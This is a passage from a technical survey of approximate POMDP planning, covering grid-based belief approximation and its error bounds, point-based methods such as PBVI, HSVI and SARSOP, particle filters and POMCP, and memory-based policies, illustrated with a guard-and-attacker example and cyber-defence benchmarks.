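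Bovy and colleagues also show that the exact problem is easier, though still NP-complete, if the player sees nothing in the periods when the state is not revealed. It is also NP-complete if neither the state's movements nor the observations involve chance, although the corresponding game against an active opponent is PSPACE-complete.

An attacker outside a warehouse often lacks informative observations. The γ-observability condition can hold only if there are at least as many possible observations as hidden states, so it fails for a guard with 100 posts and a single light. Decodability allows fewer observations, but having few of them increases the running time. For each observation, the guesser's probabilities of naming each state add up to 1, so the success rates over all states add up to at most the number of observations. With 100 posts and a light that is either on or off, ρ is at most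 0.02, only twice the success rate of a blind guess. The exponent in Dobson and colleagues' running time is proportional to 1/ρ, so for this attacker it is at least 37 times as large as at the gate.

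## How is the belief space replaced by a finite grid, and how large is the error?

When a problem has too many plans to list, a common alternative is to compute values only at a finite grid of beliefs and estimate the value of every other belief from them. The result depends heavily on where the grid points are and how values between them are estimated.

### From beliefs to a finite decision process

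The method has five steps.

1. Choose a finite set of beliefs, the grid.
2. For every grid belief g, action a and observation o, use Bayes' rule to compute the next belief U(g, a, o) and the probability P(o | g, a) of reaching it.
3. The next belief is rarely on the grid, so represent it by one or more nearby grid beliefs. Give each a weight λ, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1.
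4. Treat these weights as probabilities. The probability of moving from g to another grid belief g′ is then

   P(g′ | g, a) = Σ_o P(o | g, a) × λ(U(g, a, o), g′).

With the expected rewards ρ(g, a), this defines an ordinary MDP whose states are the grid beliefs. Solve this MDP.
5. Estimate the value of any other belief as a weighted average of the grid values, using the same kind of weights as in step 3.

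Hauskrecht proves that step 4 gives the correct grid values for any weights fixed in advance. Bayes' rule is needed only once for each combination in step 2, and solving the MDP takes time polynomial in the number of grid beliefs.

The main choice, in step 3, is between nearest-point mapping and interpolation. Nearest-point mapping gives the whole weight to the closest grid belief. Every belief in the cell around a grid point has the same estimated value, so the estimate looks like a staircase. Interpolation chooses weights so that the weighted average of the grid beliefs equals the belief itself. With two hidden states, this means drawing a straight line between the estimated values at neighbouring grid points.

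With three or more hidden states, the same belief can be a weighted average of grid beliefs in many ways. Lovejoy's *Computationally Feasible Bounds for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* (1991) introduced a grid method that, as Hauskrecht describes it, cuts the belief space into small simplices with grid beliefs at their corners. The method expresses each belief as a weighted average of the corners of the simplex that contains it. Suppose a guard is in the north, south or east, and the grid contains the six beliefs whose probabilities are multiples of one half. The belief (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) lies in a triangle whose corners are "certainly north", "north or south with even odds" and "north or east with even odds", with weights 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 respectively.

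A regular grid makes it easy to find the simplex that contains a given belief. On an irregular grid, finding the weights that give the lowest estimate requires solving a linear programme for each belief. Hauskrecht proposes a faster rule that combines one interior grid point with corners of the whole belief space, tries every interior point in turn and keeps the lowest estimate. Any interpolation grid must include those corners, because each one represents certainty about the state and cannot be an average of uncertain beliefs.

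### Five points at the gate

An example grid for the probability that the guard is present has the points 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. An attacker who watches from a belief of 0.5 sees the light on with probability 0.66, which raises the belief to 9/11, or about 0.82. Interpolation gives 8/11 of the weight to 0.75 and 3/11 to 1, so the belief moves to 0.75 with probability 0.48 and to 1 with probability 0.18. The table shows the same calculation for every grid belief.

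| Belief now | to 0 | to 0.25 | to 0.5 | to 0.75 | to 1 | Payoff from watching | Payoff from striking | Grid value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0 | 3.295 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 2.375 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.18 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0.28 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.625 | −5 | 0.625 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.54 | −0.1 | −10 | 0 |

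The value at 0.75, for example, solves v = −1 + 0.28 × 5 + 0.36v, where the 0.36v term is there because the attacker may return to the same grid belief. The starting belief of 2/3 is two thirds of the way from 0.5 to 0.75, so its estimated value is 1/3 × 1.5 + 2/3 × 0.625 = 0.917. The true value is 0.707, so the estimate is about 30% too high.

A grid of nine equally spaced points gives exactly 0.707. Interpolation makes no error where the value function is straight, and the kinks at 0.75 and 0.875 are now grid points. The third kink, at 0.419, lies between the grid points 0.375 and 0.5, and the estimate there is too high by 0.47. This error does not spread, because no look can lead to a belief between 4/11 and 2/3.

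Nearest-point mapping does much worse at the starting belief. The true value in each row is 0.707.

| Equally spaced grid points | Estimate by nearest point | Estimate by interpolation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.867 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.952 |
| 5 | 0.73 or 1.43 | 0.917 |
| 9 | 1.24 | 0.707 |
| 17 | 0.475 | 0.707 |

The nearest-point estimates fall on both sides of the true value, and a finer grid can be less accurate than a coarser one. The five-point grid gives two estimates because the belief 0.875 is exactly halfway between the grid points 0.75 and 1. Rounding it down to 0.75 instead of up to 1 nearly doubles the estimate.

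The error with nine points comes mainly from the belief 0.875, where the true value is 0 but the grid value is 1. If the attacker watches from there, the light is off with probability one quarter, and the belief becomes 0.3. Rounding moves it to 0.25, where a strike is worth 5 instead of 4, so rounding adds 0.25 to the apparent value of each look. If the light is on, the belief becomes 0.9, which rounds back to 0.875, and the same error arises on the next look. The attacker needs four looks on average to see the light off, so the error builds up to 1.

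### Why interpolation never gives too low a value

The interpolated estimates in the table are never below the true value. This holds for every POMDP with discounted payoffs because the true value function V is convex, which means a straight line between two points on its graph is never below the graph.

To prove that the estimate is never below V, suppose value iteration on the grid starts from the true values V(g). The first round differs from the true Bellman equation only in that it interpolates the value of each next belief. Because V is convex, the interpolated value is at least the true one, so no grid value goes down. Value iteration preserves order, meaning that higher inputs never produce lower outputs, so later rounds cannot lower the grid values either, and they converge to values at or above V(g). At any other belief, the estimate is a weighted average of grid values that are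 at least as high as the true ones, and by convexity the same average of the true values is at least V.

The grid MDP also describes an attacker with better information. At a belief of 6/7, the five-point grid puts weight 4/7 on 0.75 and 3/7 on 1. The probabilities would be the same if an informer gave the attacker a free tip after every look, and the tip moved the belief to 0.75 or 1 with those chances. An attacker who gets these tips can always ignore them, and so cannot do worse than the real one. Yu and Bertsekas (2004), in *Discretized Approximations for POMDP with Average Cost*, use a similar imaginary player to derive a related approximation. They also point out that a grid containing only the corners of the belief space gives the QMDP rule, because the tip then reveals the state completely.

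Nearest-point mapping has no such guarantee, as the estimates of 0 and 0.475 show. A guaranteed upper bound is useful even when it is loose, because planning programs use it to decide which beliefs need more work. Krale, Koops and colleagues give provably tighter upper bounds than earlier ones and note that tighter bounds generally take more computation.

### Choosing actions from grid values

Besides estimating values, the attacker has to choose actions, usually by one-step lookahead. It computes the exact probability of each possible next observation and the exact belief that would result, and uses the grid only to estimate the values of those beliefs.

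With the nine-point grid, lookahead gives the best decision at every belief, because the estimate is exact at every belief a look can lead to. With the five-point grid, the attacker strikes at beliefs below 0.409 and leaves only above 0.966, whereas the true threshold for leaving is 0.875. The belief after a look is never above 12/13, or 0.923, so an attacker who starts at 2/3 never leaves. This attacker watches until the first dark period and then strikes, for an average payoff of 0.51 compared with the predicted 0.917.

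The actual payoff of any policy is a lower bound on the best payoff. The attacker can therefore use the five-point grid to establish that the best payoff is between 0.51 and 0.917 without knowing its exact value. Lovejoy's paper similarly uses a grid to compute upper and lower bounds on the value function and to bound the loss from following the resulting policy.

### How large the error can be

The usual error bound for nearest-point mapping depends on how much the true value function V varies within a cell. Let ε be the largest difference in V between any two beliefs in the same cell, and suppose the discount factor γ is below 1. For each grid belief g, let w(g) be its grid value, and let E be the largest gap between w(g) and V(g) over all grid beliefs.

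At a grid belief, the grid equation and the true Bellman equation have the same rewards and the same probabilities of each observation. They differ only in the value they give to the next belief b′. The grid equation uses w(g′), where g′ is the grid belief closest to b′. The gap between w(g′) and V(b′) has two parts:

- w(g′) differs from V(g′) by at most E;
- V(g′) differs from V(b′) by at most ε, because g′ and b′ are in the same cell.

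The next belief's value therefore has an error of at most E + ε. It enters the equation multiplied by γ, so

E ≤ γ(E + ε), which gives E ≤ γε/(1 − γ).

At a belief that is not on the grid, the estimate may be off by another ε. The total error is then at most γε/(1 − γ) + ε, so

|estimate − V(b)| ≤ ε/(1 − γ) for every belief b.

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved the bound in 1996 for cells that do not overlap. Li and Bertsekas (2025), in *An Error Bound for Aggregation in Approximate Dynamic Programming*, extend it to methods that spread the weight over several representatives, as interpolation does. A representative's cell is then the set of all states that give it any weight. They require each representative to belong to its own cell, and without this condition the bound can fail. For example, if two states never change, cost 0 and 1 per period, and are each represented by the other, then each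 cell contains one state, so ε is 0 and the bound allows no error. With a discount factor of 0.95, the true total costs are 0 and 20, but the computed ones are about 10.3 and 9.7.

The bound becomes loose as γ approaches 1. Suppose we add a discount factor of 0.99 to the guard example and use the nine-point grid. Where striking is best, the value falls by 20 per unit of belief, and the cells are 0.125 wide, so ε is 2.5. The bound is then 2.5/0.01 = 250. All true values and grid values in this problem are between 0 and 10, so the bound is uninformative. The largest actual error is 1.25. To guarantee an error of at most 0.1, ε would have to be 0.001, which takes about 20,000 grid points.

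The factor 1/(1 − γ) is 100 here because the derivation allows for the worst rounding error in every period, always in the same direction. The attacker at the gate usually stops after a few looks, and a strike ends the game, so errors have little time to accumulate. *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports that no example is known in which the bound for non-overlapping cells is tight. Li and Bertsekas write that their general version of the bound can be quite poor because it ignores the sizes of the weights. A grid belief with 1% of the weight at some distant belief affects ε as much as one with all of it.

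A policy that uses one-step lookahead on the approximate values loses at most 2γ/(1 − γ) times the largest error in those values, a standard result that Hammar and colleagues use. With γ = 0.99, this factor is 198, and it multiplies the earlier factor of 100.

One way to reduce ε is to use the grid only for the difference between the true value function and a rough estimate of it, as Li, Hammar and Bertsekas (2025) do in *Feature-Based Belief Aggregation for Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems*. The bound then depends on how much that difference varies within a cell. At the gate, a natural rough estimate is the payoff of an attacker who must strike or leave at once. Subtracting it reduces ε on the nine-point grid from 2.5 to about 1. In a search for treasure at a single site, Li and colleagues used a coarser grid's solution as the starting estimate and obtained a nearly optimal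 estimate from five grid points.

### Grids with uneven spacing

A regular grid places points where they do not improve the approximation. At the gate, we can remove 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5 from the nine-point grid without changing the values at the other points. The six remaining points still give 0.707 at the starting belief, because the value function is linear from 0 to 0.375 and no look leads to a belief between 0.375 and 0.625. Five points at 0, 0.419, 0.75, 0.875 and 1 would reproduce the value function exactly at every belief.

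Choosing these points requires knowing the solution, so practical methods add points gradually. Hauskrecht's method starts at a corner of the belief space. It simulates the best action under the current estimates, draws an observation at random and updates the belief, continuing until it reaches a belief that is not on the grid. It adds that belief, then repeats this from the other corners. Every interpolated estimate may depend on the values at the corners, and better values at the beliefs that follow a corner improve the value at that corner.

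Hauskrecht tested this on a robot navigating a maze of 20 rooms, which was too hard for the exact methods of the time. The grid grew in steps of 40 points up to 400, whereas a regular grid for 20 states can have 210 points or 1,540 but nothing in between. A user who finds 210 points too coarse therefore needs more than seven times as many. However, neighbouring points are easier to find in a regular grid than in an irregular one.

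*A Heuristic Variable Grid Solution Method for POMDPs* describes an early method with unevenly spaced grid points, developed when exact methods could not handle many more than ten states. It reports good results on relatively large problems with modest computation. Zhou and Hansen (2001), in *An Improved Grid-Based Approximation Algorithm for POMDPs*, combine uneven spacing with a regular grid by varying the grid's resolution, so that a program can refine one region without refining the rest. Their method outperformed earlier grid methods. Uneven grids delay the growth in the number of points but do not prevent it when the value function bends in many places.

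### Do finer grids always lead to the right answer?

With a finite number of hidden states and a discount factor below 1, the estimates from a regular grid converge to the true values as the grid is refined. The value function is continuous on a closed and bounded set, so its variation within a cell shrinks to zero as the cells shrink. The factor 1/(1 − γ) in the error bound stays fixed, so the bound shrinks to zero too. The nearest-point estimates at the gate rose and fell as the grid grew from 3 to 17 points, but with a discount factor below 1 they would eventually converge. For interpolation, Yu and Bertsekas prove that the actual payoff of the lookahead policy also converges to the best payoff.

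Alpha vectors give a rough idea of how fine the grid must be. If payoffs are between −1 and 1 per period, every plan is worth between −1/(1 − γ) and 1/(1 − γ) in each hidden state. The value therefore changes by at most 1/(1 − γ) times the change in the belief, measured as the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities. If δ is the largest such change within a cell, the error bound becomes δ/(1 − γ)². With γ = 0.99, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 requires δ to be at most 0.00001, which takes about 200,000 grid points with two hidden states and at least 20 billion with three.

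Continuous hidden states need a different argument. Saldi and colleagues replace both the beliefs and the actions with finite sets and prove that the resulting policies approach optimality as the sets get finer. The main requirement is again that a small change in the belief or the action causes only a small change in the probabilities of the next belief.

Their construction first replaces the hidden quantity with a finite list of values, then puts a grid on the beliefs over that list. For Mareddy's patrol drone, rounding the battery charge to multiples of 10% would give 11 hidden states, and a grid with probabilities in multiples of 0.1 would have 184,756 points. Kara and colleagues note that it may not be easy in general to choose a finite set of beliefs so that every possible belief is close to one of them. They study alternatives that round the hidden state or the observations instead.

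The theorem of Saldi and colleagues does not give a rate at which the policies improve. Known methods for deriving one require the probabilities of the next belief to change smoothly in a much stronger sense, and Saldi and colleagues show that even a well-behaved sensor does not ensure this.

### Grouping the hidden states first

Refining the grid in only some regions does not help much when there are thousands of hidden states. Li and colleagues therefore group the hidden states into a smaller number of "feature states" and put the grid on beliefs about these groups.

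The example with ten gates that each have their own guard has 1,024 hidden states. An attacker might divide the gates into two zones and record only whether each zone has any guard, which leaves four feature states. A grid with probabilities in multiples of 0.1 then has 286 points instead of 3.7 × 10²³.

1. Start from a grid belief about the groups and spread each group's probability over its hidden states by a fixed rule, for example equally.
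2. Choose an action, draw an observation and update this detailed belief by Bayes' rule.
3. Add up the probabilities within each group to get a new belief about the groups.
4. Move to the nearest grid belief.

The same error bound applies, except that a cell now contains every detailed belief that maps to the same grid point. Grouping therefore works best when the states in a group give the player similar prospects. A finer grid cannot remove the error from grouping. If one guard and five guards in a zone are the same feature state, no grid, however fine, can distinguish them.

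Li and colleagues test the method on a search for treasure at up to ten sites, where the searcher does not know which sites contain one. Each site doubles the number of hidden states. They group the states by the most valuable treasure still to be found, which gives one group per site and one for "nothing left". At a resolution of 0.1, a problem with five sites has about 1.5 billion grid points without grouping and 3,003 with it. Without grouping, the computation did not finish within two hours when there were more than four sites. With grouping, it could handle many more sites, and the errors were similar on the problems both versions could solve.

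They also compare the method with others on versions of RockSample, a standard test in which a robot must find out which rocks are worth collecting, with between 257 and 102,401 hidden states. On the smaller versions, HSVI and SARSOP, which concentrate on beliefs the player is likely to reach, did as well as the grid method or better. On the largest versions they took too long, and the grid method had the lowest cost among the methods that approximate the value function. AdaOPS, which searches ahead at each decision, had slightly lower costs but did much more computation while the robot was acting.

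Hammar and colleagues apply the method to their network defender, who must decide which servers to restart after a possible break-in. They group servers by network zone. If any server in a zone is compromised, the method treats all of that zone's servers as compromised. Without grouping, the computation became impractical beyond five servers. With four servers, using two zones added less than 6% to the error compared with not grouping. Groups that a neural network learned from simulated data did about as well as the zones for a few servers but led to clearly higher costs as the number of servers grew.

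The largest test was CAGE-2, the simulated network that Le and Stadler also studied. Li and colleagues count at least 10⁴⁷ hidden states in their version and reduce them to 427,500 feature states, which record the attacker's location and next target and the decoys in place. The advance computation took 8.5 minutes, and each decision then took just under a second. The resulting defender had a lower cost than the three other methods Li and colleagues could run, two of which trained a policy by trial and error for much longer. As with Le and Stadler's defender, nobody knows how far it is from the optimum.

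The CAGE-2 test used the coarsest possible grid, with a resolution of 1, so every grid belief is certain about the feature state and nearest-point mapping rounds each belief to certainty in the most likely state. The two largest RockSample versions used the same resolution. Uncertainty enters only through the one-step lookahead, which uses a more detailed belief estimated from 100 sampled states. At the gate, this setting would leave two grid points, 0 and 1. The attacker would then value watching so highly that they would wait for two dark periods in a row before striking, just as under the QMDP rule, and would average −5.2. The good benchmark results therefore depend on a player losing little by planning as though the most likely situation were certain, which is not the case at the gate.

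## What methods avoid covering the whole belief space?

A regular grid includes many beliefs that the attacker will never hold. At the gate, every look leads to a belief between 2/23 and 4/11 or between 2/3 and 12/13, so nearly half of the interval from 0 to 1 is unreachable. With more hidden states, the unreachable share is usually much larger. Other methods compute values only for beliefs the attacker is likely to hold, and some policies don't use beliefs at all.

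### One backup at one belief

Exact value iteration looks for the best plan at every belief. Pineau, Gordon and Thrun (2003) introduced point-based value iteration (PBVI) in *Point-based value iteration*. PBVI works with a small set of beliefs and keeps one alpha vector for each. Its basic step, a backup, builds a new vector for a belief b from the current set of vectors Γ.

1. For each action a and observation o, compute the next belief U(b, a, o) and find the vector in Γ with the highest payoff there. Call it α_{a,o}.
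2. For each action a, combine these vectors into one: α_a(s) = R(s, a) + γ × Σ_o Σ_s′ P_π(s′, o | s, a) × α_{a,o}(s′).
3. Add to Γ whichever α_a has the highest payoff at b.

In the guard example, Γ starts with strike (−10, 10) and leave (0, 0), and the first backup is at the starting belief of 2/3. If the attacker watches and the light is on, the belief rises to 6/7, where leaving is best. If the light is off, it falls to 2/9, where striking is best. Step 2 combines these into the one-look plan (−0.4, 2.8), which is worth 0.667 at 2/3, more than striking or leaving. In a second backup at 2/3, the one-look plan is the best vector at 6/7, and the result is the two-look plan, worth 0.707. This is the exact answer, and the method reached it with backups only at 2/3.

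This works because an alpha vector gives the payoff of a real plan at every belief, so a vector found at 2/3 is also available at 6/7. For the same reason, the estimates are never too high. With 100 vectors, two actions and ten observations, an exact round can produce 2 × 10²⁰ plans, while a backup at one belief compares only 2,000 payoffs.

The choice of beliefs matters a great deal. PBVI finds new beliefs by simulating steps from those it already has. Pineau, Gordon and Thrun (2011), in *Anytime Point-Based Approximations for Large POMDPs*, compare several rules for choosing among the candidates and find that good rules account for the distance between points. Their method handled problems with about 1,000 hidden states, sometimes using fewer beliefs than states. A player's belief will often be outside the set, and *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent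 reinforcement learning* (2026) suggests using a one-step lookahead to refine the choice of action in that case.

### Two bounds and the gap between them

PBVI gives a lower bound on the best payoff but does not show how much better another plan might be. Heuristic search value iteration (HSVI) adds an upper bound and uses the gap between the two to choose which beliefs to update next. Smith and Simmons (2012), in *Heuristic Search Value Iteration for POMDPs*, first presented in 2004, store the lower bound as alpha vectors. Adding a vector to a maximum can never lower it, so they store the upper bound as a list of beliefs with a value for each and interpolate between them, as an interpolation grid does. The upper bound starts from the values of a player who can see the full state.

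Each trial starts at the initial belief and follows one path of actions and observations.

- The search takes the action with the highest upper bound. If that action is in fact poor, further work will lower its upper bound until another action overtakes it. A search that took the action with the highest lower bound might never discover its mistake.
- It follows the observation that contributes most to the remaining gap, which depends on both the probability of the observation and the gap at the belief it leads to.
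- It stops at depth t once the gap there is at most ε/γ^t, where ε is the gap the user will accept at the start. Discounting shrinks a deep gap on its way back to the start, so deep beliefs need less precision.

The search then updates both bounds at each belief on the path, from the deepest back to the first.

At the gate, an attacker who could see the guard would expect 5 if the guard is present and 10 if not, so when the guard is present with probability 2/3, the upper bound starts at 6.67. The lower bound is 0, from leaving. Watching has the highest upper bound, so the search chooses it. The observation "on" contributes 4 to the gap between the bounds and "off" contributes 1, so the search follows "on" to a belief of 6/7 and then, for the same reason, to 0.90. Updating the bounds at these three beliefs on the way back raises the lower bound at 2/3 to 0.707 and reduces the upper bound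 to 5.13. After this one trial, the attacker already has the best plan, but the bounds are still too far apart to prove it.

HSVI can stop at any time, and the policy it returns falls short of the best by at most the current gap between its upper and lower bounds on the value of the starting belief. Smith and Simmons prove that it always reaches the requested gap, though their limit on the number of updates grows exponentially with the depth of the search. In practice, it ran more than 100 times as fast as other methods of the time on some benchmarks, and it solved a version of RockSample with 12,545 states.

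The later method *SARSOP* (Kurniawati, Hsu and Lee, 2008) tries to work only near beliefs that an optimal policy would reach. It chooses actions and observations as HSVI does, but discards all beliefs that follow an action once that action's upper bound is below another action's lower bound. It also searches deeper where earlier results suggest that it may find a good plan. A good plan immediately raises the lower bound at the starting belief, while the upper bound there falls only after the search has lowered it for every promising action, as in the gate example.

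They compared SARSOP with HSVI2, an improved version of HSVI, on six robot tasks. The table gives the time each method took to reach a similar payoff on five of them.

| Task | Hidden states | SARSOP | HSVI2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag | 870 | 6 seconds | not reached in 2 hours |
| Underwater navigation | 2,653 | 72 seconds | 720 seconds |
| Following a patient at home | 5,408 | 960 seconds | 2,880 seconds |
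| RockSample | 12,545 | 400 seconds | 250 seconds |
| Exploration with an uncertain map | 15,517 | 5,400 seconds | not reached in 2 hours |

HSVI2 won on RockSample because it skips parts of the alpha vectors that do not matter when the robot knows its own position.

Both methods assume discounting. Without it, an upper bound can stay too high because each update relies on the bound's previous value. Suppose the light at the gate is broken and watching is free. An attacker with full sight could wait without charge and always gain 10, so the upper bound starts at 10. Each look leaves the belief at 2/3, so each update leaves the bound at 10, although the true value is 0. With the usual charge of 1 for a look, the bound falls from 6.67 to 0 in seven updates. *Sound Heuristic Search Value Iteration for Undiscounted POMDPs with Reachability Objectives* (2024) deals with bounds that get stuck by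 periodically recomputing the upper bound over all the beliefs explored so far.

### Why many hidden states need not be a problem

In Tag, a robot moves among 29 squares, chasing a target that tries to move away, much as a guard might chase an intruder. The robot sees the target only when both are in the same square. When PBVI first solved it in 2003, Tag was among the largest problems anyone had attempted. Two years later, another point-based method solved it in under a minute. Hsu and colleagues found that the reachable beliefs span at least 860 of 870 dimensions, so low dimensionality does not explain the speed.

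They propose a different measure of difficulty, the covering number. For a distance δ, it is the smallest number of balls of radius δ that together contain every reachable belief. Their argument that a small covering number makes planning easy uses a simple algorithm:

1. Search the tree of reachable beliefs down to a fixed depth h, keeping a separate list of beliefs for each level.
2. When a new belief is within δ of one already on the list for its level, copy that belief's value and go no further.
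3. Otherwise, search its successors, compute its value and add it to the list.

Beliefs on the same list are at least δ apart, so no list can be longer than the covering number for radius δ/2. The computation therefore grows with h times the square of that number, instead of exponentially with h. If payoffs per period are between −R and R, the error at the starting belief is at most

γRδ/(1 − γ)² + γ^h × R/(1 − γ).

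The first term comes from copying values and the second from stopping at depth h.

At the gate, suppose the attacker treats two beliefs as the same when the probabilities they give to the guard being present differ by less than 0.01. Each level of the tree then has at most 54 beliefs, and there are about 1,100 in total over twenty looks, compared with 2.1 million in the full tree.

In Tag the robot always knows its own position and is uncertain only about which of 29 squares holds the target. A regular grid of beliefs over all 870 states, with probabilities in multiples of 0.1, has about 7 × 10²² points. Using a separate grid over the target's squares for each robot position reduces the total to about 14 billion. That is still far more points than any planner visits, so the robot's knowledge of its own position explains only part of why Tag is easy.

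The covering number is also small when beliefs rule out most states. For example, if an attacker hears footsteps well enough to narrow a guard's location to three of 100 posts at any time, the grid needs about 5.9 million points instead of 43 trillion. Hsu and colleagues show that very smooth beliefs can have small covering numbers too. *Covering Number as a Complexity Measure for POMDP Planning and Learning* reports that, on several small benchmarks, the covering number predicted difficulty far better than the number of states did.

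Hsu and colleagues prove that approximating the value is still NP-hard when only the best policy is guaranteed to visit few beliefs. In their proof, a searcher looks for a hidden target on a network of places. The best policy is a single route that passes through few beliefs, but finding it means solving the Hamiltonian cycle problem, a standard hard problem about visiting every place once. Given a suitable set of beliefs along the best route, approximating the value takes polynomial time. This result motivated SARSOP, which tries to find such a set by sampling.

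### Planning with a sample of states

Point-based methods need the full probability tables because step 2 of a backup runs over every pair of hidden states. *Lazy Heuristic Search for Solving POMDPs with Expensive-to-Compute Belief Transitions* (2025) points out that this is impractical when there are many states and the model is slow to evaluate. It is often much easier to build a simulator, a program that takes a state and an action and produces a random next state and observation.

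A particle filter uses a simulator to estimate the belief. It represents the belief by a list of M sampled states, called particles, and the share of particles in a state is the estimated probability of that state. Le and Stadler update the list in their CAGE-2 defender as follows:

1. Pick a particle at random from the old list.
2. Run the simulator for one step from that state with the action the player actually took.
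3. If the simulated observation matches the real one, add the new state to the new list. Otherwise discard it.
4. Repeat until the new list has M particles.

At the gate, the light is off in 30% of simulated looks from the starting belief, so collecting 1,000 particles after a dark period takes about 3,300 runs. The estimated probability that the guard is present is then typically within about 0.013 of the true 2/9. An error of 0.013 changes the estimated payoff of a strike by about 0.26.

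Hammar and colleagues note that the estimate converges to the exact belief as the number of particles, M, grows. For a finite M, the error can be bounded with Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages. If the particles are independent draws from the correct belief and payoffs are between −10 and 10, the chance that an estimated payoff is wrong by more than 1 is at most 2e^(−M/200), or about 1.3% with 1,000 particles. This bound does not depend on the number of hidden states. Comparing many plans takes few extra particles. With 5,000, the chance of such an error in any of a million plans is below 0.01%. However, the particles in a running filter are not independent draws from the correct belief, because each list inherits the errors of the one before.

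A sample can also miss a rare state. If one guard in 1,000 is lazy, a list of 1,000 particles contains no lazy guard 37% of the time. Since a guard's type never changes, no later observation can restore that possibility, just as if its prior had been zero. Rejecting simulations that don't match the observation also becomes slow when observations are detailed. If the attacker sees twenty independent lights, each equally likely to be on or off, only about one simulation in a million matches.

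Once the player has a sample of states, it can plan by simulation. POMCP (Silver and Veness, 2010) applies Monte Carlo tree search to histories of actions and observations. Each simulation starts from a state drawn at random from the sample. At every history already in the tree, the program takes the action with the highest average payoff so far, plus a bonus for actions it has rarely tried. When it reaches a new history, it adds it to the tree and plays to the end by a simple rule, such as choosing actions at random. It then updates the averages along the path with the total payoff. When time runs out, the player takes the action with the highest average at the root, makes a real observation and starts again.

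The simple rule can give misleading values at first. An attacker at the gate who chose at random among striking, leaving and watching in every period would expect about −2.2 from the starting belief. The first simulations therefore give watching a value of about −3.2, almost as bad as an immediate strike, while leaving is worth 0. Watching comes out best only after the search has tried it often enough to find that a strike is worthwhile after a dark period. With unlimited simulations and a correct belief, POMCP finds the best action, but after a limited number it gives no bound on the error.

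Another approach fixes a set of random scenarios in advance and builds only the branches that occur in them. In the gate example, 100 scenarios give at most 100 beliefs after twenty looks, compared with about a million in the full tree. *Lazy Heuristic Search* reports that this works well when there are many possible observations.

According to *Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Graph Search* (2025), planners that search during play handle larger problems than those that compute a whole policy in advance. *Neural Value Iteration* (2025) says that point-based methods lost attention because they scaled poorly. The alpha vectors they use need an entry for every hidden state, which makes them impossible to store for a problem like CAGE-2. The paper tries to revive these methods with neural networks.

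### Policies that keep no belief

The simplest policy of this kind depends only on the last few actions and observations. At the gate, an attacker who remembers only the latest light does best to look once, then strike if the light is off and leave if it is on, for a payoff of 0.667. An attacker who remembers two lights can follow the best policy exactly and gets 0.707.

Kara and colleagues relate the loss from using a finite window to filter stability, the rate at which a belief stops depending on its starting point. They also show that the player can learn a finite-window policy without knowing the model. Their version of Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action from experience, treats each window as a state and converges to a nearly optimal policy when the filter is stable enough. Windows fail when old evidence stays relevant. In the tiger problem with 65% accurate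 listening, the best policy requires one side to lead by five sounds, which an agent that remembers only four sounds can never count.

A neural network can learn what to remember from past observations. A recurrent network, such as an LSTM, keeps a list of numbers and updates it after each observation. A transformer takes in a stretch of past observations and learns which ones to use. Neither has to compute probabilities or be given a model, but both need a lot of training in a simulator.

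*Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability* (Simon, Libin and Mees, 2025) compared such policies for an attacker in a simulated network. Each game has a newly generated network of five to eight computers, and the attacker must gain full control of two sensitive ones, each of which adds 100 to its score. A scan subtracts 1 and reveals one kind of fact about a computer. An attempt to break in subtracts 3 and succeeds 90% of the time if the computer has the right combination of operating system and software, but otherwise fails. Each observation contains only the result of the latest action, so an attacker who does not record a scan's result loses it.

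All five policies learn with PPO, which uses the results of many games to adjust a neural network in small steps towards actions that did better than expected. One policy sees only the latest observation. Each of the others adds either a window of recent observations, a running record of everything found so far, an LSTM or a transformer. Simon and colleagues ran 250 trials per version to find good settings, then trained each version five times from different random starts for five million steps.

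The running record did best. Its performance levelled off after about one million training steps, compared with two million for the transformer and four million for the rest. The record, the window and the transformer finished the task in 15 to 20 steps on average, with total payoffs between about 140 and 180. The LSTM needed almost twice as many steps, and the policy without memory needed far more.

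Among the successful policies, the attacker with the running record scanned first and then chose the right attack, while the transformer never learned to scan and tried each attack in turn. Guessing adds only a small penalty in this test because each computer has only four possible combinations. If the right attack always works, the average penalty is about 7.5 for guessing, against 5 for two scans and one attack. With 100 combinations, the penalty for guessing would be about 150.

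The test suits the running record unusually well because the facts the record stores stay true for the whole game. At the gate, such a record would soon show only that the light had been both on and off at some time, so the attacker would have to rely on the latest light. Simon and colleagues expect hand-made records to become brittle when computers change during an attack, and they did not test networks larger than eight computers.

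They also tested whether an attacker could memorise its training networks. An attacker trained on four fixed networks averaged 195 on those four but failed badly on 100 new ones. An attacker trained on a new network in every game averaged 167 on both the training networks and the new ones.

### Guarantees, requirements and failures

| Family | Guarantee | What it needs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
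| Point-based methods with two bounds | A limit on the loss from the starting belief, whenever the method stops | Full probability tables and a starting belief | Too many hidden states, or reachable beliefs that are spread widely |
| Tree search with particles | Finds the best action in the limit of unlimited simulations and particles | A simulator, and time to compute at each decision | Long delays before payoffs, detailed observations, rare states missing from the sample |
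| Finite windows | A limit on the loss that depends on how fast the filter forgets | A model, or enough experience to learn from | Old evidence that stays relevant |
| Recurrent and transformer policies | None | A simulator and millions of practice steps | Situations unlike the training ones, and unlucky training runs |

Hammar and colleagues ran several of these methods on CAGE-2. Each test lasted 100 periods, and a lower cost is better. Cardiff, the top method on the benchmark's leaderboard, combines PPO with a division of the task into levels.

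| Method | Advance computation | Time per decision | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, latest observation only | 1,000 minutes | 0.01 seconds | 280 |
| PPO with a particle filter | 1,000 minutes | 0.01 seconds | 119 |
| Cardiff, latest observation only | 300 minutes | 0.01 seconds | 13.7 |
| POMCP | none | 0.05 seconds | 38.7 |
| POMCP | none | 30 seconds | 29.5 |
| C-POMCP, a version tailored to CAGE-2 | none | 0.05 seconds | 25.1 |
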